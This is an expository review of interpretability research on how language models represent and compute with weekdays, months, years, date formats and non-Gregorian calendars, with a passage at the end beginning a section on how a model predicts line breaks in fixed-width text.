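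Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested such a curve by steering along it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer, and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Then they replaced the model's activation with points along the curve. Between Monday and Thursday, probability shifted smoothly from each day to the next. Along a straight line between the same endpoints, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and some of it went to words that are not days of the week.

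They also measured how much the model's answers differed from day to day. For two sets of answer probabilities p and q, the distance was

d(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²).

For weekdays, distances along the curve of activations had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along a curve through the answers. For months, the correlation was 0.89. Using straight-line distances between activations lowered the correlations to 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months. In a reverse test, the researchers searched for activations that would make the answers change smoothly, and the resulting paths stayed closer to the curve than a straight line did. The correlations are based on distances between the average positions of the days and months, so they provide little evidence about the activations between those positions. The smooth steering is more direct evidence for a continuous ring.

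Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, drew the same kind of curve but steered much earlier in the model, at layer 2. They changed the activation of the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. As they moved around the ring at constant speed, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 produced a smoother change.

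They then measured how sensitive the late activation was to very small changes in the layer-2 activation. The Jacobian J contains the derivative of every coordinate of the late activation with respect to every coordinate of the layer-2 activation. The square root of the sum of its squared entries measures sensitivity across all directions in one number. Earlier experiments had found that activations from normal text tend to lie where sensitivity is low. Around the weekday ring, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times higher sensitivity was between the days than at them.

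| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The effect is large only along the ring, and in GPT-2 XL it is absent in every other direction. Part of the effect comes from the model's scores for the names of the days. When Gupta and colleagues excluded those words from the output, the seven peaks shrank but remained.

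### Looking for something between the days

If the stretches between days on the ring represent something, some inputs should put activations there, and the obvious candidates are times of day. Gupta and colleagues tested sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]" with 22 different hours. The main direction for clock time was almost perpendicular to the plane of the ring, at 88 degrees. Within the plane, early hours shifted a day towards the previous one and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If time were spaced evenly around the ring, the first and last hours of a day should lie about 26 degrees either side of its centre. Phrases such as "very rainy" also shifted days about as much as times of day did.

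The small shifts did not affect the model's predictions about time either. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation along the ring, up to halfway to a neighbouring day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large shift along the direction from early to late, with its component along the ring removed, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the hour mostly separately from the day of the week.

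Another possibility is that a point between two days represents doubt about which of them is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the wording to shift the likelihood from one day to the other. As the days became equally likely, the activations moved 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre along one day's spoke, but no further from the nearest spoke. When the sentence favoured the other day, 76 to 95 per cent of the activations lay along that day's spoke. Averaging these activations could give a point between the days even if few of them lay there.

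This test is least informative for neighbouring days, because their clusters are too close together to separate cleanly. Gupta and colleagues also took their readings at the full stop, although in natural text the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size after the weekday.

For natural text, the researchers collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring and the rest to test it. Activations for the same day were scattered over about 0.65 of the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so activations seemed to fill the gaps between days. The researchers then put each of the seven days at the end of every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 and revealed seven distinct clusters, which showed that the preceding words had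 mostly moved all the days together without turning the ring. A model processes text from left to right, so this test could not detect an effect of later words, such as "night" in "Monday night".

The smooth steering and the staircase are compatible. Layer 28 is close to the output, so a mixture of two activations there can turn almost directly into a mixture of two answers. After steering at layer 2, the remaining layers can still push an in-between activation towards one day or the other. Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on Wurgaft and colleagues' weekday questions and again found steps with early steering and a smooth change with late steering. Smooth changes from steering near the output are therefore poor evidence that the model has a continuous scale of time within the week.

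The evidence for seven separate states also has limits. Researchers do not fully understand why some regions of activation space have low sensitivity, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies activations that occur in normal use. The higher sensitivity between days may partly reflect the curve that the researchers drew through the seven averages, though claims of a continuous ring depend on the same kind of curve. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are especially likely to look discrete because they have only seven values. Their result does not show whether the yearly loop, which has hundreds of intermediate dates, is also discrete.

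## Calendar arithmetic carried out in base ten

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Sheridan Feucht, Tal Haklay and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months by turning the month into a number, adding in base ten and turning the sum back into a month. The model also represents the months as a circle, but it doesn't add by counting forward around the circle.

### Two ways to add six months to August

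If the months are 30 degrees apart and January is at 30 degrees, August is at 240. Six months is half a turn, which leads to 420 degrees, the same position as 60, so the answer is February. A network can compute such a rotation by multiplying sines and cosines:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Small networks trained only on modular addition can add roughly by rotation. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* mentions that this method is usually called the "Clock" algorithm and that a rival, "Pizza", fits some of these networks better. Rotation was therefore a natural guess for calendar questions too, and Engels and colleagues described the circles of days and months as the fundamental unit of computation in those questions.

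According to Feucht and colleagues, Llama instead finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14 and converting 14 to February. The two methods give the same answer, but different questions should be difficult under each. On a circle, counting four months from November is no harder than counting four months from January, but addition needs an extra step for November because 11 + 4 = 15 and there is no fifteenth month.

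The researchers asked Llama about every month, weekday and hour of the day, with offsets of up to two full cycles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. January and Monday count as 1, and midnight counts as 0.

| Task | Questions | All | Sum within one cycle | Sum beyond one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 65.3 | 100 | 55.0 |
| Weekdays | 98 | 71.4 | 95.2 | 64.9 |
| Hours | 1,152 | 70.8 | 100 | 60.6 |

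Questions that pass the end of the cycle also have larger offsets on average, which could make them harder for any method. But the gap remains when the offset is at most twelve months. Of those questions, Llama correctly answered all 66 that stayed within the year and about two thirds of the 78 that did not, or 81.9 per cent overall.

The accuracies alone are still weak evidence. Engels and colleagues found that the closely related Llama 3 8B answered nearly all month questions correctly, but they used different wording and compared only the scores of the twelve month names. Wording also greatly affects Llama 3.1's accuracy, which fell to 18.8 per cent when Feucht and colleagues turned the month question into one about a pregnant woman's due date.

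### The layer where the inputs combine

To trace the calculation, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a form of patching in which a training procedure chooses the part of the activation to replace. It looks for a few directions, the columns of a matrix R, that hold one ingredient of the problem. If h is the activation for the question under test and h′ the activation for another question, the patched activation is

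h + R Rᵀ(h′ − h).

Suppose the question under test is "two months after April" and the other is "six months after October". Replacing the starting month with the other question's should change the answer from June to December, two months after October. Replacing the offset should change it to October, six months after April. Replacing the answer should give April, six months after October. The researchers trained the directions on 3,584 pairs of questions for each task and tested them on 512 others. Eight directions in the 4,096-dimensional space were enough for months and weekdays.

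The decisive step happened in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token of the question. The table gives the percentage of successful replacements for the two inputs just before that MLP and for the answer just after it.

| Task | Starting value | Offset | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Plain addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

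After the MLP, the success rate for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, evidently because the MLP had combined the month with the offset. Plain addition used the same layer, although its two inputs were harder to separate before the MLP.

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the calendar circle, using the same kind of probe as Engels and colleagues. At the token that names the starting day or month, they found a circle throughout the model. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already present by layer 18. If the model had calculated the answer by rotating around the circle, the circle should have been present where it did the calculation. The probe examined only the five largest principal components, so it could have missed a faint circle. The case for addition therefore depends more on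 the patching experiments that followed.

### Exchanging sums and months

If Llama answers calendar questions by first computing an ordinary sum, part of its activation for "6+8=" should also work in a question about months. Feucht and colleagues copied that activation's component along the answer directions of both tasks into month questions, where a sum of 14 should make Llama answer "February". At layer 18, this worked about as often as Llama answers month questions correctly without intervention. The success rate was at least 40 per cent on all three calendar tasks. Llama did not answer with the sum, except on the hours task, where the answers are numbers.

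Copying activations in the other direction, from month problems into addition problems, is more informative. If Llama had computed only a position in the year, activations from "six months after August" should make the addition problem produce 2, or perhaps "February". If it had added, the result should be 14. Llama gave the full sum in a little over 60 per cent of cases, counting some answers that were exactly 100 too high, and the patch never raised the probability of a month's name. Three months after June and fifteen months after June are both September, and would occupy the same point on a twelve-month circle, but the patched activations produced 9 for the first and 21 for the second.

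Feucht and colleagues also applied the patch to month questions that Llama had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October". The addition prompt produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of cases, so Llama had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. The success rate was about the same for month questions in general, which suggests that wrong answers come mostly from the conversion. In the other 37 per cent, the sum may have been wrong, or the patch may have failed to transfer it. Llama is also poor at explicit questions such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", so taking a remainder seems to be a general weakness.

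Some patches produced answers that were 100 too high. A patch from "six months after August", for example, raised the probability of both 14 and 114, and 114 was sometimes the more likely answer. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama does not need to represent hundreds in calendar questions, because the sums are small. Circles based on ten would have the same effect. The periods the researchers found for sums were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 share a position on every circle. If the model had used a base-twelve code in the same way, the extra answer should have been 144 too high.

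### Steering months with probes for sums

To test these circles directly, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain additions to predict where a sum lies on each circle, then used the probes' directions to change the sum in calendar questions. For example, "Four months after March" has a sum of 7, which sits at 252 degrees on the period-10 circle. Moving the point to 216 degrees, with matching changes on the other circles, sets the sum to 6, which should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over all questions, the answers moved to the intended months, days and hours. Because the probes were trained without calendar questions, this is good evidence that the calendar tasks use the same number code as plain addition.

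But the circles do not fully control the answer. The researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius to steer it. Steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". For this reason, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), an account of the same research by the company where many of its authors work, calls the story compelling but incomplete.

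### Twenty-eight neurons

The parts of the MLP that do the adding are few. Each neuron in it contributes a fixed vector d to the activation, multiplied by two numbers that depend on the input h:

SiLU(g · h) × (u · h) × d.

Here g and u are also fixed vectors, and SiLU is a function that stays close to zero for negative inputs. Feucht and colleagues selected the 28 neurons in layer 18's MLP, about 0.2 per cent of the total, whose vectors d aligned most closely with the answer directions for addition. The same criterion gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

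The researchers then switched off either these neurons or all the others in the same MLP. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The calendar tasks used offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Unaltered | Only the 28 active | The 28 switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |
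| Plain addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution, but accuracy without them is still well above chance, so Llama must reach some answers in other ways.

Each neuron responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the circle of the same period. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons use one of their two factors mainly for the starting hour and the other mainly for the offset. For example, one period-5 neuron has a factor that is active for hours divisible by 5 and another that is active for offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Both are active for 15:00 plus six hours, and the sum, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. Several neurons of this kind cover the possible remainders, and their vectors add up to one that points to the right place on the circle.

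In Goodfire's example of August plus six (8 + 6 = 14), the sum is at 0 on the period-2 circle and at 4 on the circles of period 5 and 10. These positions determine the last digit, but a longer period is needed to distinguish 14 from 4. A circle of period 100 could in principle represent the whole sum, but 14 and 15 would be only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 180 degrees on the period-2 circle. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two period-2 neurons, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours.

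The weekdays fit this account less well. Llama appears to use mainly periods 2, 5 and 10 for them, which cannot distinguish a sum of 4 (Thursday) from a sum of 14 (Sunday). Yet it correctly answers more than 90 per cent of the questions with offsets of up to seven days, so it must have some further information about the size of the sum. Feucht and colleagues think their selection probably missed neurons with longer periods. When only the 28 neurons were active, most of the additional errors in plain addition occurred with large numbers.

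The numbering of the weekdays is also odd. Patching from weekdays to addition gave sums that were four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In the steering experiments, treating Saturday as 0 gave the most consistent results. These numberings may be compatible, because if Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and 10 and 0 share a position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. The researchers suggest that the weekdays have no settled numbering for a model to learn, but say they do not understand how Llama numbers them.

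### Representing a cycle and computing with it

Feucht and colleagues conclude that a circle in a model's representations need not be what the model computes with. Two other experiments show that the calendar circles still affect the answer, but neither intervened on the addition itself. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the token for the starting day or month, before the model copied that information to the end of the question. Changing August to September there will change the answer whether the model then rotates the circle or adds 9. Wurgaft and colleagues steered around the circle at layer 28, after the circle for the answer had formed. The circles relevant to the addition are those of the decimal number code, which is why Goodfire can describe circles as "real computational objects" based on the same experiments.

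Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B, and only questions that count forward. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a task that does not state the offset. A typical prompt described a conference scheduled between January 13 and March 13 and continued "This is the same time as between May 13 and". The model had to infer an interval of two months and answer July.

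For each pair of months in the prompt, Arora and colleagues isolated the part of the last activation that depended on the two months jointly, by averaging over the third month and subtracting the effect of each month alone. For all three pairs, this part was arranged regularly by the interval between the months, but only January and March give the interval that the task requires. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the part for that pair at layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the parts for the other pairs made almost no difference. Control experiments suggested that the regular arrangements can arise simply because the months occur together in the prompt, so finding one does not show that the model uses it to produce the answer.

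From about layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found the addition, Llama relied instead on a part that depended on all three months and tracked the answer. When Arora and colleagues replaced the inferred interval between two months with the corresponding interval between two hours, they recovered much of the accuracy lost by removing the original. This suggests that different kinds of calendar question share a mechanism, but they did not test whether it works in base ten.

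The gap between representing and computing is not limited to calendars. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. Its activations placed the numbers on a curve, but changing them along a single straight direction was enough to change which number it chose. The model copies the first number to the position of the second and adds the two representations:

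x = v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ turn each number into a position along its direction. Pairs in which the first number is larger then lie on one side of a line in this plane, and the other pairs lie on the opposite side. Some neurons compare the numbers within limited ranges, and later ones combine their results. A comparison needs only the order of the numbers, so it has no obvious use for the curve. Hindupur and colleagues allow that addition and cyclic concepts may depend on more intricate shapes.

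### How far base ten reaches

Llama answers the question "What month is six months after August?" with a code whose periods come from decimal numerals and the ways people use them, even though the question contains no digits and neither the year nor the week is divided into tens. Goodfire attributes this to the network's limited number of parameters, which makes training favour reusing an existing mechanism for a related task. This is plausible, but the experiments examined the model only after training. The number twelve matters at the last step, when Llama turns the sum into a month, but Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how it does this.

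The calculation also depends on which month begins the year, although an ideal circle of months has no starting point. August is month 8 only because people count from January. If the year began in March, August would be month 6 and February month 12. Six months after August would then be 6 + 6 = 12, which stays within the year, and Llama always answered month questions of that kind correctly.

Converting the sum to a month could be much easier in base twelve. Fourteen would be written 12 (one twelve and two), and its last digit would identify February. A model that learned circles of period 12 from such numerals could read the month from the sum, although weekdays would still need a separate conversion because 7 does not divide 12. Chinese allows a comparison without an invented notation, since its names for the months and for Monday to Saturday contain their numbers. If Llama numbers the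 weekdays inconsistently because they lack a settled order, a model trained mainly on Chinese should number them more consistently.

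## Years, date formats and calendars other than the Gregorian

Years do not repeat as months do, and models arrange them along an open curve instead of a circle. Modell and colleagues took activations for the years 1900 to 1999 from GPT-2 small and measured how far along the curve each one lay. The rank correlation with the true order was over 0.99. Karkada and colleagues explain such curves by how often people mention two years together, which depends on the interval between them. They explain the circle of months by the same symmetry in word counts.

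People chose the event that the year 2026 is counted from and the base that the number is written in. The order of the years is not a convention, and the length of a Gregorian year comes from the Earth's orbit.

### Distance from the present

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked twelve models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They compared each model's million ratings with edit distance and with two other distances:

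d_log(i, j) = |log i − log j|

d_ref(i, j) = |log|R − i| − log|R − j||

Here R is a reference year, and the middle minus sign becomes a plus when the two years are on opposite sides of R. The first distance, d_log, is the logarithmic spacing that fits plain numbers. The second, d_ref, applies the same compression to the time between each year and the present. The d_log distance between 1985 and 1995 is 0.005, slightly less than the 0.006 between 1595 and 1605. With R = 2025, the d_ref distance is 0.29 for the recent pair and only 0.02 for the older pair.

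When the prompt presented the values as numbers, d_log best predicted most models' similarity ratings. When it presented them as years, d_ref was the best predictor for most models, and edit distance also predicted the ratings better than it had for numbers. The pattern was clearest in the larger models, which also rated future years as more alike than past ones.

Li and colleagues set the reference year R to 2025 because fitting it generally gave uninterpretable values. In a separate analysis, they looked for the period in which neighbouring years received the lowest similarity ratings. Five models had a fairly clear low point, which was 2010 in Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 in Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 and 2020 in two Qwen2.5 models, and 2024 in GPT-4o. It is therefore well supported that these models have a reference point in the recent past, but the exact year remains uncertain.

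If people counted years from an event 500 years earlier, the present would be 2525 instead of 2025. Every d_log would shrink, but every d_ref would stay the same, so ratings that follow d_ref do not depend on the convention for where the count starts.

In the ten open models, linear probes recovered d_log from early layers and d_ref from later ones. The two ended at similar strength in the Llama models, while in the Qwen models d_log dropped sharply as d_ref peaked. Edit distance was also readable in the later layers of the largest models, so those layers still carry information about a year's decimal digits.

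Li and colleagues also found that roughly 1 per cent of the neurons in each network were consistently more active for years than for the same values presented as numbers. In the larger models, these neurons' average activity was lowest near the present and rose roughly with the logarithm of the distance from it. The researchers did not intervene on the neurons or the probed directions, so these results do not show that the models use them.

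Three text-embedding models also placed years in the distant past and future close together. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the training text already has this structure, and suggest that future years look alike because few documents describe events in them. But embedding models are trained networks too, so corpus counts would be more direct evidence.

### The present year and the tense of a verb

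Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) provide better causal evidence in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave models prompts such as "In 1960 there" and found the first year for which a present or future verb was more likely than "was" or "were". In 13 models without further training as assistants, this year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data.

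In OLMo 2 7B, a single direction carried the information about the year that determined the verb's tense. Replacing an activation's component along this direction with the component from another year changed the tense to match that year. This worked at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. The tokenizer splits 2002 into 200|2, so the model must have combined the two pieces by layer 4.

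The year of the switch also followed the training data. Between the two stages of OLMo 2's pretraining, it moved from 2020 to 2024 in the data, based on counts of the phrase "In [year] there" followed by a verb. In the 7B model, it moved from 2022 to 2024. The switch therefore reflects when people wrote the text rather than how they number years.

A model that is told the current year may name it correctly without adjusting its verb tenses to match. A version of OLMo 2 1B trained with the year in its instructions named a newly stated current year exactly in 94.6 per cent of cases, but it switched tense at that year in only 1.7 per cent. Among the newer models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5 27B had the highest rate for tense, at 53.3 per cent.

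### Decades and eras

Base ten may also shape how models group years. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) analysed release dates of songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B. After a rotation made the directions for time approximately sparse, those directions separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Such a rotation favours directions that respond to a limited range of years, but it doesn't specify where a decade begins. The boundaries could come from the digits or from the habit of talking about "the eighties", which also depends on base ten. In base twelve, the digits and the habit would both favour groups of twelve years.

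A probe can also predict dates moderately well without finding a timeline. In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), a probe on GloVe word vectors explained half of the variation in historical figures' years of death. But within a single century, the predicted order had a correlation of only 0.05 with the real order. The vectors mainly distinguished broad eras, such as antiquity and the Middle Ages.

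### One day, several notations

The table shows some ways of writing a single day.

| Notation | The same day |
|---|---|
| Year first | 2026-12-05 |
| Day first | 05/12/2026 |
| Month first | 12/05/2026 |
| Month first, no separators | 12052026 |
| Japanese era calendar | December 5, Reiwa 8 |
| Chinese sixty-term cycle | year Bing Wu, day Gui Chou |

The order of day and month is a convention, and it can change an answer. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) asked models which date falls 10,000 days before 5/4/2025, and had to accept both 18 November and 17 December 1997 because the starting date could be read as 5 April or 4 May.

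Tokenizers can also split dates in the wrong places. Grouping digits in threes from the left turns 12052026 into 120|520|26, so the first token combines the month with part of the day. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao scored tokenizations with a fragmentation ratio, which adds penalties for splitting a year, month or day, for losing separators, and for other differences from a division into whole components. Across six formats and six models, the ratio correlated with accuracy at −0.42. GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 71.2 per cent with dates like 05/12/2026 and 61.2 per cent with dates like 05122026.

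Dates with separators take more tokens, so where a tokenizer cuts a date probably matters more than how many cuts it makes. The ratio does not explain the differences between models well. Qwen2.5 7B's tokenizer splits dates into single digits and has a ratio of 0.55, against 0.29 for Llama 3. Yet Qwen2.5 7B averaged 57.1 per cent over three kinds of date task, compared with 50.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

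Bhatia and colleagues then used probes to find the layer at which a model's activations show whether two differently written dates are the same. For dates from 1600 to 2010, a probe reached 80 per cent accuracy at layer 12 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and at layer 4 in the 7B model. They conclude that larger models reassemble dates in earlier layers. But for dates from 2010 to 2025, the 7B model needed 17 layers and the 1.5B model 16, so the trend does not hold for all periods.

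### Tokenization against the internal timeline

In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) compared how fragmentation and the model's internal arrangement of dates affect temporal reasoning. They translated 750 English questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa and wrote the dates in each question in four formats, which gave 15,000 questions. Some questions used the Islamic (Hijri) or Chinese lunar calendar. The tasks were date arithmetic, time zone conversion and working out whether an event came before or after a date.

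Their first measure was a version of the fragmentation ratio with weights fitted to human ratings. The second, temporal linearity, was how well a linear regression could predict parts of a date, such as the year, from activations. The table shows how each measure correlated with accuracy. The fragmentation column covers only date arithmetic in three of the languages.

| Language | Fragmentation | Linearity |
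|---|---|---|
| English | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | | 0.75 |
| German | | 0.44 |
| Arabic | −0.89 | 0.34 |
| Hausa | −0.97 | 0.10 |

A regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models gave the same division. In Arabic and Hausa, which the researchers class as low-resource languages because less text is available in them, fragmentation was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of −0.126. In English, German and Chinese, linearity was the stronger predictor, at 0.087, and fragmentation had almost no effect.

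This does not mean that fragmentation explains why models do worse in Hausa than in English, because nearly every tokenizer fragments Gregorian dates less in Hausa by the paper's averages. Llama 3, for example, scores 0.12 in Hausa and 0.34 in English. Fragmentation seems to do more harm where a model has had little text from which to learn to repair it. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that two languages are too few to represent low-resource languages in general. Because the regression has only 35 years to fit, its linearity score is informative only if it accurately predicts years left out of the fitting.

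### Reiwa 8

The Japanese calendar, or wareki, uses Gregorian months and days but restarts the year count with each era. Reiwa began on 1 May 2019, when Emperor Naruhito acceded, so the first four months of 2019 belong to Heisei 31 and the rest to Reiwa 1. Subtracting 2018 from the Gregorian year gives the Reiwa year, so 2026 is Reiwa 8. To convert dates correctly, a model therefore needs the eras' start dates as well as subtraction.

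Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, tested five models built for Japanese and four trained mainly on English, as well as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The Japanese models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 converted Gregorian years to Japanese era years (wareki) almost perfectly. Among the models trained mainly on English, Llama 2 13B was right over 90 per cent of the time, but Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B did much worse.

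Calculating dates across a change of era was harder. Asked for the date ten years after September 19, Heisei 27, a model should answer September 19, Reiwa 7. The best-documented Japanese model, llm-jp-3-13b, scored 99 per cent on the change from Heisei to Reiwa and 82 per cent on the change from Showa to Heisei. All the Japanese and English models did badly on the changes of 1912 and 1926, and DeepSeek-V3 also struggled with them. The paper's printed example for this task wrongly treats Tenpo 14 (1843) and Koka 3 (1846) as ten years apart. If the models received that example, it may have lowered some scores.

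A common error was an impossible year such as Heisei 37, which a model would produce if it added 27 and 10 without converting the sum. Llama makes a similar error when it adds months correctly but fails to convert the sum into a month. Sasaki and colleagues did not look inside the models, so the similarity is only suggestive.

In a third task, the models recalled the birth years of Japanese people. All of them did better with Gregorian years, and the Japanese models sometimes gave a Gregorian year even after three examples in wareki. To explain the results, Sasaki and colleagues counted year expressions in llm-jp's training text. Accuracy on era changes correlated at 0.996 with how often the later era's years occurred, though this rests on only four era changes. Their second explanation, that recall fails where Gregorian years outnumber wareki ones, has weaker support because the correlation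 they report is positive, which would mean that recall was better there.

### Six calendars and a sixty-day cycle

*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tests conversion between the Gregorian calendar and the Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Shaka (Indian national) calendars. A typical question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for the date ten days later in another, while others ask when a festival falls. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, averaged 34.5 per cent accuracy on dates from 1960 to 2060, and accuracy fell sharply for future dates.

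Every model scored higher, by 4 to 17 percentage points, when it started from a Gregorian date. Miao and colleagues attribute this to how common Gregorian dates are in training text. Half of the question templates are yes-or-no questions, and the right answer is always yes, so a tendency to agree would raise a model's score. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 59.3 per cent. GPT-4o scored 95.3 per cent when it wrote code that called a conversion program.

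Han and Liu (2026), in *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes*, tested newer models on the Chinese cycle of sixty terms, which has been used to date days since the late Shang period. To find a day's term, one can count from 1 October 1949, a Jia Zi day, the first in the cycle. From then to 5 December 2026 is 28,189 days, or 469 full cycles and 49 days, which gives the fiftieth term, Gui Chou. Finding the weekday requires the same count. Because 28,189 is a multiple of 7, both dates are Saturdays.

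Without writing out any reasoning, eleven open models got 0 to 4 per cent of the terms in the sixty-day cycle right, while those with at least 4 billion parameters got 34 to 84 per cent of the weekdays right on the same 100 dates. A weekday is easier to guess than one of sixty terms, but always giving the most common weekday would score only 21 per cent. Han and Liu suggest that the models recall weekdays from text instead of counting.

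With reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 got 98 per cent of the sixty-day terms right and Qwen3.8 27B got 86 per cent, but Qwen3 32B got only 2 per cent. Its written reasoning, like that of the other Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters, almost never contained a date with its correct term, so it had no correct starting point to count from. Giving it a reference table with the counting rule raised its score to 29 per cent, which shows that it had lacked necessary information but also often failed to use that information correctly.

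*Ticktack* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2025) built the sixty-year version of the cycle into models by adding an encoding that gives each year an angle of 6 degrees times its place in the cycle. The year 2026, the 43rd in the cycle, therefore has the same angle as 1966, and a second coordinate distinguishes the two years. With the encoding, Llama 2 7B's score on questions about a long span of history rose from 21.5 to 58.5 per cent, compared with 37.6 per cent after ordinary further training. Qwen2.5 3B scored only 0.3 points higher with the encoding than with ordinary training. A control with an arbitrary cycle, such as fifty years, would show whether the Chinese cycle itself matters.

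### Where the Gregorian bias comes from

Almost all the evidence for a Gregorian bias is behavioural, consisting of scores on conversion, arithmetic and recall. The studies of models' internal representations used Gregorian years. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues included Hijri and lunar dates in their questions, but measured linearity only on Gregorian formats.

A shortage of examples is the better explanation on present evidence. For the same dates, finding the day in the sixty-day cycle requires the same count as finding the day of the week, yet models do far better on the day of the week, which people write about more often. The newest reasoning models can close most of this gap by calculating. A model's timeline can also be poorly ordered for a familiar calendar. In Qwen3's later layers, the Gregorian years from 1990 to 2024 form nearly straight lines in English, German and Chinese, but not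 in Hausa. Scarce text may therefore cause both the errors and the disorder inside the model.

The tense experiment suggests a way to look for a deeper bias. In OLMo 2's early layers, the direction for tense also worked with activations from four-digit numbers that were not years, so in those layers it responds to numerals that look like Gregorian years. To test a year that doesn't look like one, researchers could take a Japanese model's activation for "Reiwa 8" (2026), copy its component along the corresponding direction into a sentence about 1960, and check whether the verb changes from past to present. If it does, the two notations share a timeline, at least for tense. Researchers could also check whether that timeline has breaks at 1989 and 2019, when the Japanese count restarts.

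## Line breaks in fixed-width text

Much source code, email and legal text has a fixed maximum line width. When the next word would go past the limit, the writer or a program inserts a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line. The width is a convention, since a sentence means the same at 50 characters a line as at 80. To predict where the newlines fall, a language model has to keep track of how many characters are already on the line. The text does not state that number, and the model receives only tokens, which are not labelled with their lengths.

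*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. In the main example, lines are limited to 50 characters. The current line has 42 characters and ends with "called", and the next word is "aluminum". Eight characters remain, but the word needs nine, including the space before it, so the model should predict a newline.

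The model has to infer the width from earlier lines. If one line has 47 characters and the next begins with a five-letter word, the width must be at least 47, and it can be at most 52 because the word and the space before it did not fit. The researchers removed all newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped the text at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

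### Counting characters from token lengths

Haiku's embeddings encode the length of each token, and its attention layers then add up these lengths. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head outputs a weighted average of information from the current and earlier tokens.

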